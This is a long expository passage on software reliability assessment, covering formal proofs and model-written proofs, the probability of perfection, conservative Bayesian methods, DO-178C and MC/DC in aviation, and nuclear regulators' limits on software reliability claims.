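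In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three complete systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the unproved code that connects those protocols to the network and the operating system, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

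Proofs have been rare partly because they take experts a long time to write, and language models are changing that. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of a proof automatically, and on 27% in Lean, which requires more of the proof to be written out. On proof-writing problems in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

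It matters little that a model wrote the proof, because an ordinary program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The problems proved this way were small compared with a flight-control system. Even if proofs become easier to produce, a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what the users need.

### The probability of perfection

Proofs, inspections and careful working practices are all meant to leave no faults in a program. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini therefore describe them as evidence that a program may be perfect, rather than that its failure rate is below a particular figure. Nobody can explain why a thorough review should imply 10^-9 failures per hour instead of 10^-7, but it is much easier to explain why it might leave no faults.

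The probability of perfection is the probability that a program contains no fault that could ever cause a failure of the relevant kind. If the concern is safety, a misspelt label on a screen does not count. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings. It can be a property of a population, such as the proportion of programs written in a certain way that are perfect, or an assessor's confidence that one specific program is perfect. The calculations below use the second meaning. The proportion would be a good basis for the assessor's confidence if it were known.

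Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that a claim of perfection has two advantages over a failure rate. It holds for any length of time, since a perfect program never fails. It also holds when the operational profile changes, as long as the possible inputs and the correct responses stay the same. For example, a till that handles every basket correctly will do so at a wholesaler's as well as in a corner shop.

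Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence that flight software has no catastrophic faults would by itself meet the aviation requirement that such failures are not expected in the life of the whole fleet. The probability of any such failure would be at most 0.1, about the same as a rate of 10^-9 per hour gave for the earlier fleet of a thousand aircraft. But the public would hardly accept software with a 10% chance of having a fault that made it fail on one flight in a hundred, so testing is still needed to put an upper limit on the failure rate in case the software is faulty.

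### What failure-free testing adds to a 90% chance of perfection

Let P be the probability of perfection, and suppose the program has run for t hours without a failure. If it is faulty, its chance of surviving t hours is some number s, which depends on its unknown failure rate. Let m be the average of s over everything the engineer believes about faulty programs. Before the test, the chance that the program would survive t hours was

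P + (1 − P)m.

A faulty program survives 2t hours with probability s². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the average of s² is at least m². The chance of surviving 2t hours was therefore at least P + (1 − P)m². Dividing this by the chance of surviving the first t hours gives the chance that a program that has already survived t hours will survive another t, which is at least

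(P + (1 − P)m²)/(P + (1 − P)m).

The engineer does not need to know m, because she can use the value that gives the lowest bound. With P = 0.9, the bound is close to 100% if m is near 0, since a faulty program would almost certainly have failed already, or if m is near 1, since even a faulty program would probably survive again. The bound is lowest, at 97.4%, when m = 0.49, which corresponds to a program that fails about once in 1.4t hours. For any P, the lowest value is 2√P/(1 + √P).

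Strigini and Povyakalo prove a more general version for any length of future use. If future use is k times as long as past use, m^(k+1) replaces m². The table gives the resulting minimum chances of surviving, alongside the result for no prior knowledge.

| Further time without failure | No prior knowledge | P = 50% | P = 90% | P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10t | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
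| 100t | 1% | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

With no prior knowledge, the chance that software will run without failure falls towards zero as the period of operation lengthens. But if the software has a probability P of being perfect, that chance never falls below P. Reasoning from a probability of perfection is therefore useful for software that will run far longer than anyone can test it.

It helps less when the requirement is a limit on the hourly failure rate. With P = 0.9, after t hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is at most about 0.039/t. Lowering that bound to 10^-9 takes about 39 million failure-free hours, compared with a billion for the engineer with no prior knowledge. A thousand copies running at once would still need about four and a half years.

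Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose predicting only a short way ahead, because flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, whereas all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion. They suggest that a regulator first ask for confidence in the first six months of service, when the fleet is small. If nothing fails, those flights support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

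With P = 0.9, a thousand test flights without a failure give at least a 92.7% chance that the next 10,000 will have none. If those also succeed, the 11,000 flights give the same minimum for the next 110,000, and five steps bring the total to 161 million flights. The chance of completing all five steps is at least 90%. Multiplying the five minimums would understate it, because each assumes a different failure rate for the program if it is faulty. The passengers at each step bear the remaining risk.

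A single failure invalidates the argument because it reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Since the engineer has made no claim about how a faulty program behaves, the worst case is then that it fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults appears to have one, its operators normally withdraw it until they have found the cause.

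### Pairing a complex program with one that may be perfect

As the last section showed, multiplying the failure probabilities of two versions is unsafe because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities that avoids this problem, and the chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains it. One program, or channel, does the full job and is too complicated for anyone to believe it perfect. The other is very simple and only has to bring the system to a safe state if the first fails dangerously, so the system fails dangerously only if both channels do.

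Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. An imperfect simple channel might still work when needed, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The probability of system failure is then at most

p_A × p_B.

This multiplication is valid because imperfection, unlike failure, does not depend on the input. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, however difficult the demand is.

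An assessor does not know either probability, however, and her doubts about them may be connected. If the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, they may have got both channels wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that a common cause makes both channels fail for certain. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates for the two channels, the result is

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

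In the chapter's example, C is 10^-5 and the other two are each 10^-3, so the system fails on about 1.1 × 10^-5 of demands. Most of that comes from C, so making the complex channel ten times as reliable would lower the total only to about 1.01 × 10^-5.

The value of P_B in this example requires 99.9% confidence that the simple channel is perfect. With 90% confidence, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^-4, only nine times better than the complex channel alone.

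### When the assessor can state only part of a prior

Like Salako and Muhammad's method, Strigini and Povyakalo's bound uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the few probabilities an assessor can defend. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to examine an argument that engineers sometimes make informally. For example, an engineer who is 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 might claim only that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, and treat that weaker claim as certain.

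The weaker claim is not cautious enough. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the program's probability of failure per demand is exactly 10^-5 and a 1% chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.01, ten times what he claimed. In general, if there is a probability x that the failure probability exceeds a limit y, the worst-case chance of failure is x + y − xy. To treat a failure chance of one in a thousand as certain, he would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of one in ten thousand.

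A few tests help a great deal, because they rule out programs that nearly always fail. An expert who is 99% confident that a program's failure probability is no more than 0.0005 has to allow for an overall probability as high as 0.0105 before any tests, but only 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. Further tests cannot bring this figure below 0.0005, since the expert has not said how far below the limit the program might be. It can fall towards zero only if she also gives some probability to the program being perfect. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable estimating the chance that a simple program is perfect than the chance that a complicated, certainly imperfect program almost never fails.

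A full prior distribution can look cautious and still give optimistic results. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 90% chance of being perfect and, if it is faulty, treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A faulty program would fail on half of all demands on average, which seems very pessimistic. But such a program would almost certainly fail in testing, so after 1,000 demands without a failure, this assessor concludes that the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 is about 0.006%. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case is 2.6%, more than 400 times higher.

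Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior to calculate that a test needed 4,602 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad found a similar difference when they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and allowed any distribution within each range. The number needed rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the ranges and the length of future use.

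### Doubts about whether the tests are independent

All of these calculations assume that each demand is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who thinks this is probably true but is not sure. Their model includes the program's probability of failure on demand and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the second probability is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so passes after the first add no evidence.

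In their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to tests being positively correlated in some way. Her confidence that the program meets its limit first rises as it passes more tests, and then falls towards zero. A small example shows why. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, and the assessor starts with these beliefs:

| Hypothesis | Initial probability | Failure probability on demand |
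|---|---|---|
| Good program, independent tests | 60% | 0.00005 |
| Bad program, independent tests | 35% | 0.001 |
| Bad program, results never change | 5% | 0.001 |

After 5,000 passes, the bad program with independent tests is almost ruled out, and confidence that the limit is met has risen from 60% to 90%. After 100,000 passes, that confidence has fallen to about 7%. Even the good program would be expected to fail five times in 100,000 independent tests, so a perfect record would be surprising unless the results never change.

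The conclusion is a reasonable response to a record that is too good, even though it seems absurd. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the oracle may be missing failures. An engineer who sees a much longer clean record than she expected should check for both. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also describes cases in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than one with none, because isolated failures can show that the results do vary.

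The effect depends heavily on the assessor's other beliefs. In the small example, she gave no probability to the program being perfect, although a perfect program would also produce a record without failures. If she moves 10 percentage points from the good program to a perfect one, her confidence after 100,000 passes is about 67% instead of 7%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for perfection greatly reduces the effect of doubts about independence.

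### Where the 90% comes from

The 97.4% bound is only as good as the 90% that goes into it. If future use is as long as the test and P is high, the worst-case chance of failure is about (1 − P)/4, so the test reduces the initial doubt about perfection by a factor of only about four. An assessor who says 99% when 90% would be justified reports a chance of failure ten times too low, and a record without failures will not reveal the mistake.

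Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the figure. One is the record of earlier products that the same organisation built in the same way. By the rule (n + 1)/(n + 2), eight perfect products would justify a figure of 90%. But nobody can know that these products were perfect, only that people examined them carefully and used them for a long time without trouble. Ten million failure-free hours for each product would support a failure rate below 3 × 10^-7 per hour at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours could still have 30 failures.

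Strigini and Povyakalo propose claiming a failure probability so close to zero that it makes no practical difference over the planned use, rather than claiming perfection. Earlier products can provide evidence for this weaker claim, but only if their combined experience is long compared with the planned use, which is seldom true of a new airliner.

The other source is the proportion of faults that each checking step is known to catch. Suppose that programs of a certain kind typically contain five faults before the final checks, and that the checks have a 98% chance of catching each one. If they catch or miss each fault independently, the chance of catching all five is 0.98^5, or about 90%. But both figures come from counts of the faults eventually found in earlier programs, and those counts may be incomplete. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a misunderstanding that hides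 one fault from a reviewer may hide another.

Rushby and colleagues suggest asking the people who approve software how many of, say, 100 systems that had passed a particular set of checks might ever fail because of a flaw the checks were meant to find. They also suggest counting how many such systems have been in use without ever failing in that way. They acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt experts' judgement of failure probabilities. People who estimate probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, soon find out whether they were right. A software expert sees few products and almost never learns the true failure probability of a very reliable one.

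The studies of proved software show how much the answer depends on what the 90% refers to. CompCert's record gives some support for a high probability that the stages its developers proved correct are perfect. The distributed systems had comparable proofs of their protocols, but all the code that could make the system fail has to be perfect, including code the proofs don't cover. An assessor who took the protocols' good record as evidence for the whole system would have been wrong.

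Conservative methods at least state the assumption as a single probability, so a colleague can challenge it and recalculate the result. That is much harder when an engineer simply declares that good practice makes a program safe. Strigini and Povyakalo say that the evidence needed to support such a number is not widely available, and that for now the approach may suit organisations that keep good internal records of their products. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

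## How aviation approves software without a failure rate

Airliners fly with software for which nobody has had to calculate any of these probabilities. To get a program approved, a manufacturer shows the regulator how its engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it. The usual standard is DO-178C. RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. According to Daniels and Tudor, DO-178C made minimal changes to the core of DO-178B, the 1992 version.

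The law does not require manufacturers to follow DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety rules, but a manufacturer that uses it must follow it in every applicable respect. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) permits other methods that ensure an equivalent level of software safety. It is hard to argue that another method is equivalent, because DO-178C gives no figure for the level of safety it achieves.

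### A limit for the system but not for its software

The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes conditions caused by errors, so the 10^-9 limit covers software faults in principle. However, the calculation that checks a design against the limit leaves them out.

Suppose an aircraft has three identical flight-control computers and can fly on any one of them, and each has a hardware failure once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three computers fail in a one-hour flight is (10^-4)^3, or 10^-12, which is a thousand times below the limit. But the computers run the same program. If a software fault stops all three at once at a rate of 10^-8 per hour, the aircraft is ten times over the limit, however good the hardware is. The engineers' calculation leaves out that rate. Littlewood and Strigini ask manufacturers to at least repeat such calculations with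 a range of software failure rates, to see how much the result depends on them.

The FAA accepts "development assurance" in place of a failure rate. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under FAA guidance, exhaustive tests and direct inspection may be enough for simple systems. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible or require too many tests, so the manufacturer may rely on development assurance, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

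DO-178C sets no rate because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote. These are published methods for predicting reliability from facts about development, such as a program's structure or how fast testers find defects. A 1992 draft of DO-178B, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, said more specifically that the methods did not deserve confidence "to the level required for this purpose". The older wording fits the evidence on growth models better, since they can work well for moderately reliable programs and fail only when used to show extreme reliability.

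### Levels and objectives

Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if the software misbehaved. The worst effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines which of the standard's objectives the developers must meet. An objective is something they have to show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking, a requirement known in the standard as independence.

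| Level | Worst effect | System limit per hour | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although the failure rate allowed for the system is a hundred times lower. The two are the strictest coverage rule and a check on any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source code. The count understates the difference, because Level A also requires independence for 12 more objectives. Nobody derived the lists from the failure rates, and the standard does not explain why the extra work should make failures a hundred times rarer.

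### From requirement to test

Airliners have spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes grip. The same movement in flight could be disastrous. A simplified requirement might be that the spoilers extend if the pilot has armed them and either the landing-gear struts are carrying weight or the wheels are turning.

The developers break each such high-level requirement into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. They also record which code implements which requirement. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes this traceability as running in both directions. Tracing forwards from a requirement shows whether anyone forgot to implement it, and tracing backwards from the code shows whether it does anything that nobody asked for. Backward tracing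 should expose code like the hidden flight simulator that Daniels and Tudor recall in Microsoft's Excel 97, which a user could launch with a particular series of keystrokes.

An independent reviewer then checks the code against the requirement. A programmer who misread "or" as "and" will probably misread it again when checking their own code. A second person may read it correctly, though the experiments with separately written programs suggest that some misunderstandings are common enough for both people to share.

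The testers write their tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. They also judge the results against the requirements, so if a requirement is unsafe, a program that meets it still passes. Because they choose inputs to check each requirement, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use, passing every test does not provide statistical support for a failure rate.

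### Modified condition/decision coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. Statement coverage means that the tests have run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, adds that for each condition in a decision, a pair of tests must show that changing only that condition can change the outcome.

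The spoiler rule has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Armed | Struts loaded | Wheels turning | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the struts, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the wheels. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as 11 tests.

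Suppose the programmer gets the wheel signal backwards, so that the code treats stopped wheels as turning. Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage of the command to extend the spoilers, and tests 1 and 2 give decision coverage. The faulty code passes both because the wheel signal doesn't affect the result when the struts are loaded. MC/DC requires an additional pair like tests 3 and 4, which the code fails.

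Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place, so that the spoilers extend if they are armed and the struts are loaded, or if the wheels are turning. This code passes all four tests, which also give it full MC/DC. Yet the spoilers extend whenever the wheels turn, even if the pilot has not armed them. Replacing test 2 with an unarmed case in which only the wheels were turning would still have satisfied the rule and would have caught the fault, so whether a test set with full coverage catches a fault can depend on which tests were chosen.

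Coverage also can't reveal missing code, since there is nothing to run. If the tests derived from the requirements don't run some of the code, the developers have to find out why. They may have overlooked a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose.

### What a proof may replace

*Certification of Safety-Critical Software Under DO-178C and DO-278A* lists five companion documents that RTCA published with DO-178C. DO-333, the one on formal methods, allows developers to replace some reviews and some tests with mathematical analysis. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the developers must justify their assumptions, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true.

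A proof that the spoiler code meets its low-level requirement would cover all eight combinations, including the one that exposes the misplaced brackets, and could replace the tests of that requirement. Without those tests, there would be no statement coverage to measure, so the developers would instead have to show that the proofs cover every requirement completely and that the code does nothing unintended. They would still have to run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about the program's text does not show how the processor behaves. Such tests might catch errors like the CompCert bug that came from an incomplete description of a processor. A proof counts towards the objectives, but it does not give the software a failure probability.

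Daniels and Tudor think that proof has become affordable. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which the organisers put 48 errors into automotive designs. A human review, a commercial checking tool and a formal tool called Modelworks each found all 48, and Modelworks found an unplanted 49th. It was also 60–80% faster. This is encouraging evidence about cost, but Tudor's company makes Modelworks, and because every method found all the planted errors, the trial cannot show which method misses the fewest.

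### Whether good practice is enough

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summed up the aviation position this way: a very low failure probability is required, but because nobody can prove it, regulators adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". In their 2011 retrospective, they stood by the substance of this summary, though they reported that some people had called it a caricature. They argue that good practice is a reasonable way to get good software, but that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice improves the chances.

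The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) took a similar view of process evidence in general. A factory that makes thousands of identical parts can judge its process by sampling some of them and then trust the rest, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The council concluded that better processes can lead to better software, but that the connection is too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable.

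The 2011 retrospective distinguishes two groups who reject a numerical requirement. Some engineers believe that a failure probability for design faults can't be obtained, so demanding one wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. They also tend to be dissatisfied with the existing standards. Others use Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend DO-178B, saying that the standard was right not to require 10^-9 because nobody can demonstrate it.

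The worry about self-deception is serious. If regulators demanded 10^-9 for every program, manufacturers would supply it, and the easiest ways to do so are those that earlier sections found inadequate, such as multiplying the failure rates of separate versions. This is a reason not to require a number that nobody can support, but a much weaker reason to leave software out of the system's total. Leaving it out has the same effect on the arithmetic as assuming that the software never fails. Littlewood and Strigini add that the two groups cannot settle which practices are better without asking which would make accidents rarer, and that is a question about probabilities.

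In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson objects that MC/DC is extremely expensive and that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. The spoiler example shows that MC/DC can catch a fault that weaker coverage misses. Justifying the expense would require knowing how often such faults survive the reviews and the other tests, which the example cannot show. Jackson wants developers to state the few properties that matter most, such as that the spoilers never extend in flight, and argue directly from tests and analysis that the software has them. An outsider should be able to check the argument with much less effort than it took to build.

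DO-178C rests on an argument of this kind, but the argument is implicit. In a project called Explicate '78, NASA's Langley Research Center wrote out the reasoning that the standard contains or implies, and the FAA published the report. With the argument written out, a critic can ask what each objective contributes to it, which is difficult when the standard is a list.

John Rushby applies the probability of perfection to DO-178C's levels. In his reading, every level is meant to ensure the same property, freedom from faults that could cause a failure of the relevant severity, and the higher levels justify more confidence in it. Suppose Level C work justifies 90% confidence and Level A work 99%, and that a faulty program at either level would fail once in a million hours. The chance of failure in the next hour is then 10^-7 at Level C and 10^-8 at Level A, although neither process provides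 evidence of how often a faulty program fails.

However, nobody has measured the 90% or the 99%. "Perfection" also has a narrow meaning here, because manufacturers may get software approved with known problems still open. The FAA has separate guidance on managing those problems.

European regulators have been reluctant to rely on process alone for flight controls. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a common fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls, and wanted further protection in the design. They object that the document behind this position was a draft that EASA never formally issued, and that the research it relied on does not show that separately written software would solve the problem. They may be right about separately written software. EASA's wish for protection that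 does not depend on the main program is easier to defend, because such protection would help even if the process had failed.

### The accident record

In 1993, hardly any software approved under DO-178B was in service, so nobody could say how it would perform. In 2022, Daniels and Tudor reported that in nearly 30 years no airliner had been lost in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make the same claim for modern aircraft generally. They find this record notable because the methods are elementary, mainly code reviews, automated checks of the code and testing, with very little formal proof.

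At nine hours a day, the 27,012 jets in Boeing's count would fly about 89 million hours a year. The fleet was smaller for most of the period and many aircraft carried older software, so a billion hours is a rough guess at the total behind this record. By the failure-free formula, a billion hours without such a loss supports an upper limit of 3 × 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence. That limit covers all the software on board together, and it is about thirty times lower than the 10^-7 that the British authority allowed for all catastrophic system failures combined. With only 300 million hours, the limit would be 10^-8, still ten times lower than the British figure.

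The record is also a partial answer to the objection that a method's past success can justify only modest claims. Suppose that 100 different critical programs have each completed a whole service life without causing a loss. By the rule (n + 1)/(n + 2), a similar program has a 99% chance of doing the same. This is close to the regulatory requirement that the failure not be expected in the life of all aircraft of the type.

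But the billion hours are an average over many aircraft types, and a new type may contain software unlike anything before it. The record also covers whole aircraft, whose backup systems and pilots often recover from a malfunction, so the software may have failed much more often than the losses suggest. The record also can't show which objectives mattered. No comparable fleet has flown with critical software that went without MC/DC, so the record neither confirms nor refutes Jackson's complaint.

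Industry is also pressing regulators to accept software that wasn't developed to any standard but has a long service history. The airliners' record doesn't support that proposal, because their software did go through the process.

A count of lost aircraft leaves out upsets that pilots recover from. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

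One of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun to send spikes of false data, including false values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To guard against such spikes, when one value suddenly jumped, the flight-control computers ignored it and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The bureau found a flaw in the design of this algorithm. If spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could treat a false value as real and push the nose down.

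A set of tests could give full MC/DC of that code without including two spikes at the critical interval, because MC/DC covers the conditions in each decision and not the time between events. The bureau knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, so statistical testing under realistic conditions would have needed about 84 million hours for a 95% chance of finding the problem. That rate is within the FAA's limit for hazardous conditions but 36 times too high for catastrophic ones, though an estimate from a single event is very uncertain. Regulators certified the A330 in 1993, soon after DO-178B appeared, so the case is evidence about the general approach more than about that edition.

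The Airbus recall of November 2025 also followed an upset that the crew survived. EASA's emergency directive described a limited, uncommanded pitch-down and named a malfunction of the elevator and aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that, in the worst case, such a movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Regulators had accepted both the newer software and the earlier version that replaced it on most of the affected jets, so their approval had not revealed that the newer version was more vulnerable. Airbus did not say in its first explanation whether the newer version lacked an adequate requirement to guard against data corrupted by radiation or had one that the code failed to meet. Whether the case counts against DO-178C depends on which of these was true.

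### Software that did what its requirements said

Daniels and Tudor's claim covers only software that failed to implement its requirements. In several accidents, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because a requirement made them wait until the struts on both sides registered weight. The aircraft overran the runway. Jackson, in a simplified account of the same accident, stresses that water on the runway kept the wheels from turning. An aircraft in that state matches test 3 in the spoiler example, where the correct result is that the spoilers stay down, so a tester would have marked the dangerous behaviour as a pass.

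Jackson thinks the engineers might have noticed the problem if they had written the requirement in terms of whether the aircraft was on the ground, instead of the signals used to infer this. They would then have had to ask when the signals could be wrong. In 2007, another A320 overran a runway at São Paulo. The pilot had moved only one thrust lever to reverse, and the software was required to hold back devices that slow the aircraft until both levers were at idle or reverse.

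The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A function called MCAS moved the aircraft's tail surface to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, but it read only one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software implemented its requirements correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case typical but egregious, because the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

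The FAA's rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, which should have ruled out the design of MCAS. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category the single-failure rule does not cover, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Boeing had not tested in a simulator how pilots would react when a failed sensor activated MCAS and set off other alarms at the same time. The rating also determines how much evidence the software needs, so a mistaken rating weakens every later check, even if the developers follow DO-178C perfectly.

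Defenders of DO-178C can fairly answer that following it shows the software meets the requirements supplied by the aircraft's designers. The wider system assessment, which other standards cover, determines whether those requirements are safe. This distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but the 10^-9 limit applies either way, because it covers conditions caused by errors in the requirements.

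The MAX also shows that an average over the whole fleet can hide a much higher crash rate in one model. About 387 of the aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them, some 22 months after the first entered service. Even if all of them had flown nine hours a day for the whole period, they would have flown only 2.3 million hours, so the two crashes give a rate of at least 8 × 10^-7 per hour. That is more than eight times the British allowance for all catastrophic system failures combined, even though the makers had followed the approved process for software.

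The US Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification that called for manufacturers to clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. The FAA implemented this instruction in its 2024 guidance. Where a design relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the manufacturer should now work with pilots and human-factors specialists to verify that the crew will notice the failure and can act in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the safety analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly.

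## How nuclear regulators limit the credit given to software

Unlike aviation regulators, Britain's nuclear regulator lets operators claim a failure probability for software, but it limits how low the figure can be. Operators can normally claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands (10^-4) for a computer-based safety system. If the plant needs more protection than that, the rest has to come from separate equipment, preferably with no software in it.

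### Testing a system that rarely acts

A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as the temperature and pressure of the cooling water. When one of them passes a set limit, the system shuts the reactor down and, if necessary, starts emergency cooling. Unlike flight-control software, it may go for months without having to act, so its reliability requirement is stated as a probability of failure on demand.

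A tester can simulate demands one after another instead of waiting for real ones. By the formula for failure-free tests, about 46,000 demands without a failure support a limit of 10^-4 on the probability of failure on demand, at 99% confidence. If each simulated demand takes five minutes, one set of equipment can run them all in 160 days, and ten sets can do so in 16. At one real demand a year, the same evidence would take 46,000 years.

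Modest claims need far fewer tests. A data processing and control system at Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station, passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which gave at least 98% confidence in its safety claim. By the formula, that result supports a claim of no more than about one failure in a hundred demands.

Skipping the waiting time between demands is valid only if nothing that happens during it affects the result. For example, a program might slowly fill its memory and fail after eight months. A tester who restarts the computer before each five-minute demand will never see this failure, though it may occur when an operator leaves the computer running.

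The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, addresses part of this problem in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors. Under the guide, every statistical test must start with the system in an identical state, and the equipment must have the same configuration as in the plant. This makes the tests independent, but the operator still has to show that the plant's computers will be in that state when a real demand comes. ONR also wants a long on-site trial of the complete system (for example, 12 months for the most important reactor safety systems), which might reveal slow faults.

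Simulating the demands realistically is also difficult. When a pipe leaks, pressure, temperature and water level change together, and a test that varies them separately may never make the software follow the path it would take in a real leak. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) warns that testers may need software that simulates plant faults, and that somebody has to validate that software as well. Eleven regulators and technical bodies, including ONR, from nine countries wrote the document to set out their shared positions.

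### From demands to accidents

If a fault occurs f times a year and the plant's protection system fails on a fraction p of those occasions, the fault leads to an accident f × p times a year. Adding a second protection system that fails independently on a fraction q of occasions reduces this to f × p × q.

Suppose an operator wants each kind of fault to cause an accident less than once in ten million years (10^-7 per year). The computer fails with probability 10^-4 and the second system with probability 10^-3. The fault frequencies below are invented for illustration.

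| Fault | Occurrences per year | Accidents per year, computer alone | Accidents per year, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of normal feedwater | 1 | 10^-4 | 10^-7 |
| Small coolant leak | 10^-2 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| Break of a main coolant pipe | 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 10^-11 |

The computer alone is good enough for pipe breaks because they are so rare, but the operator needs the second system for the two more frequent faults.

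An accident frequency of 10^-7 per year is about 10^-11 per hour, nearly a hundred times stricter than the aviation limit. Yet neither system needs a probability of failure below 10^-4 per demand. This is partly because demands are rare, with even the most frequent fault in the table occurring only once in 8,760 hours. The rest of the difference comes from multiplying the two failure probabilities, which is the weakest step in the calculation.

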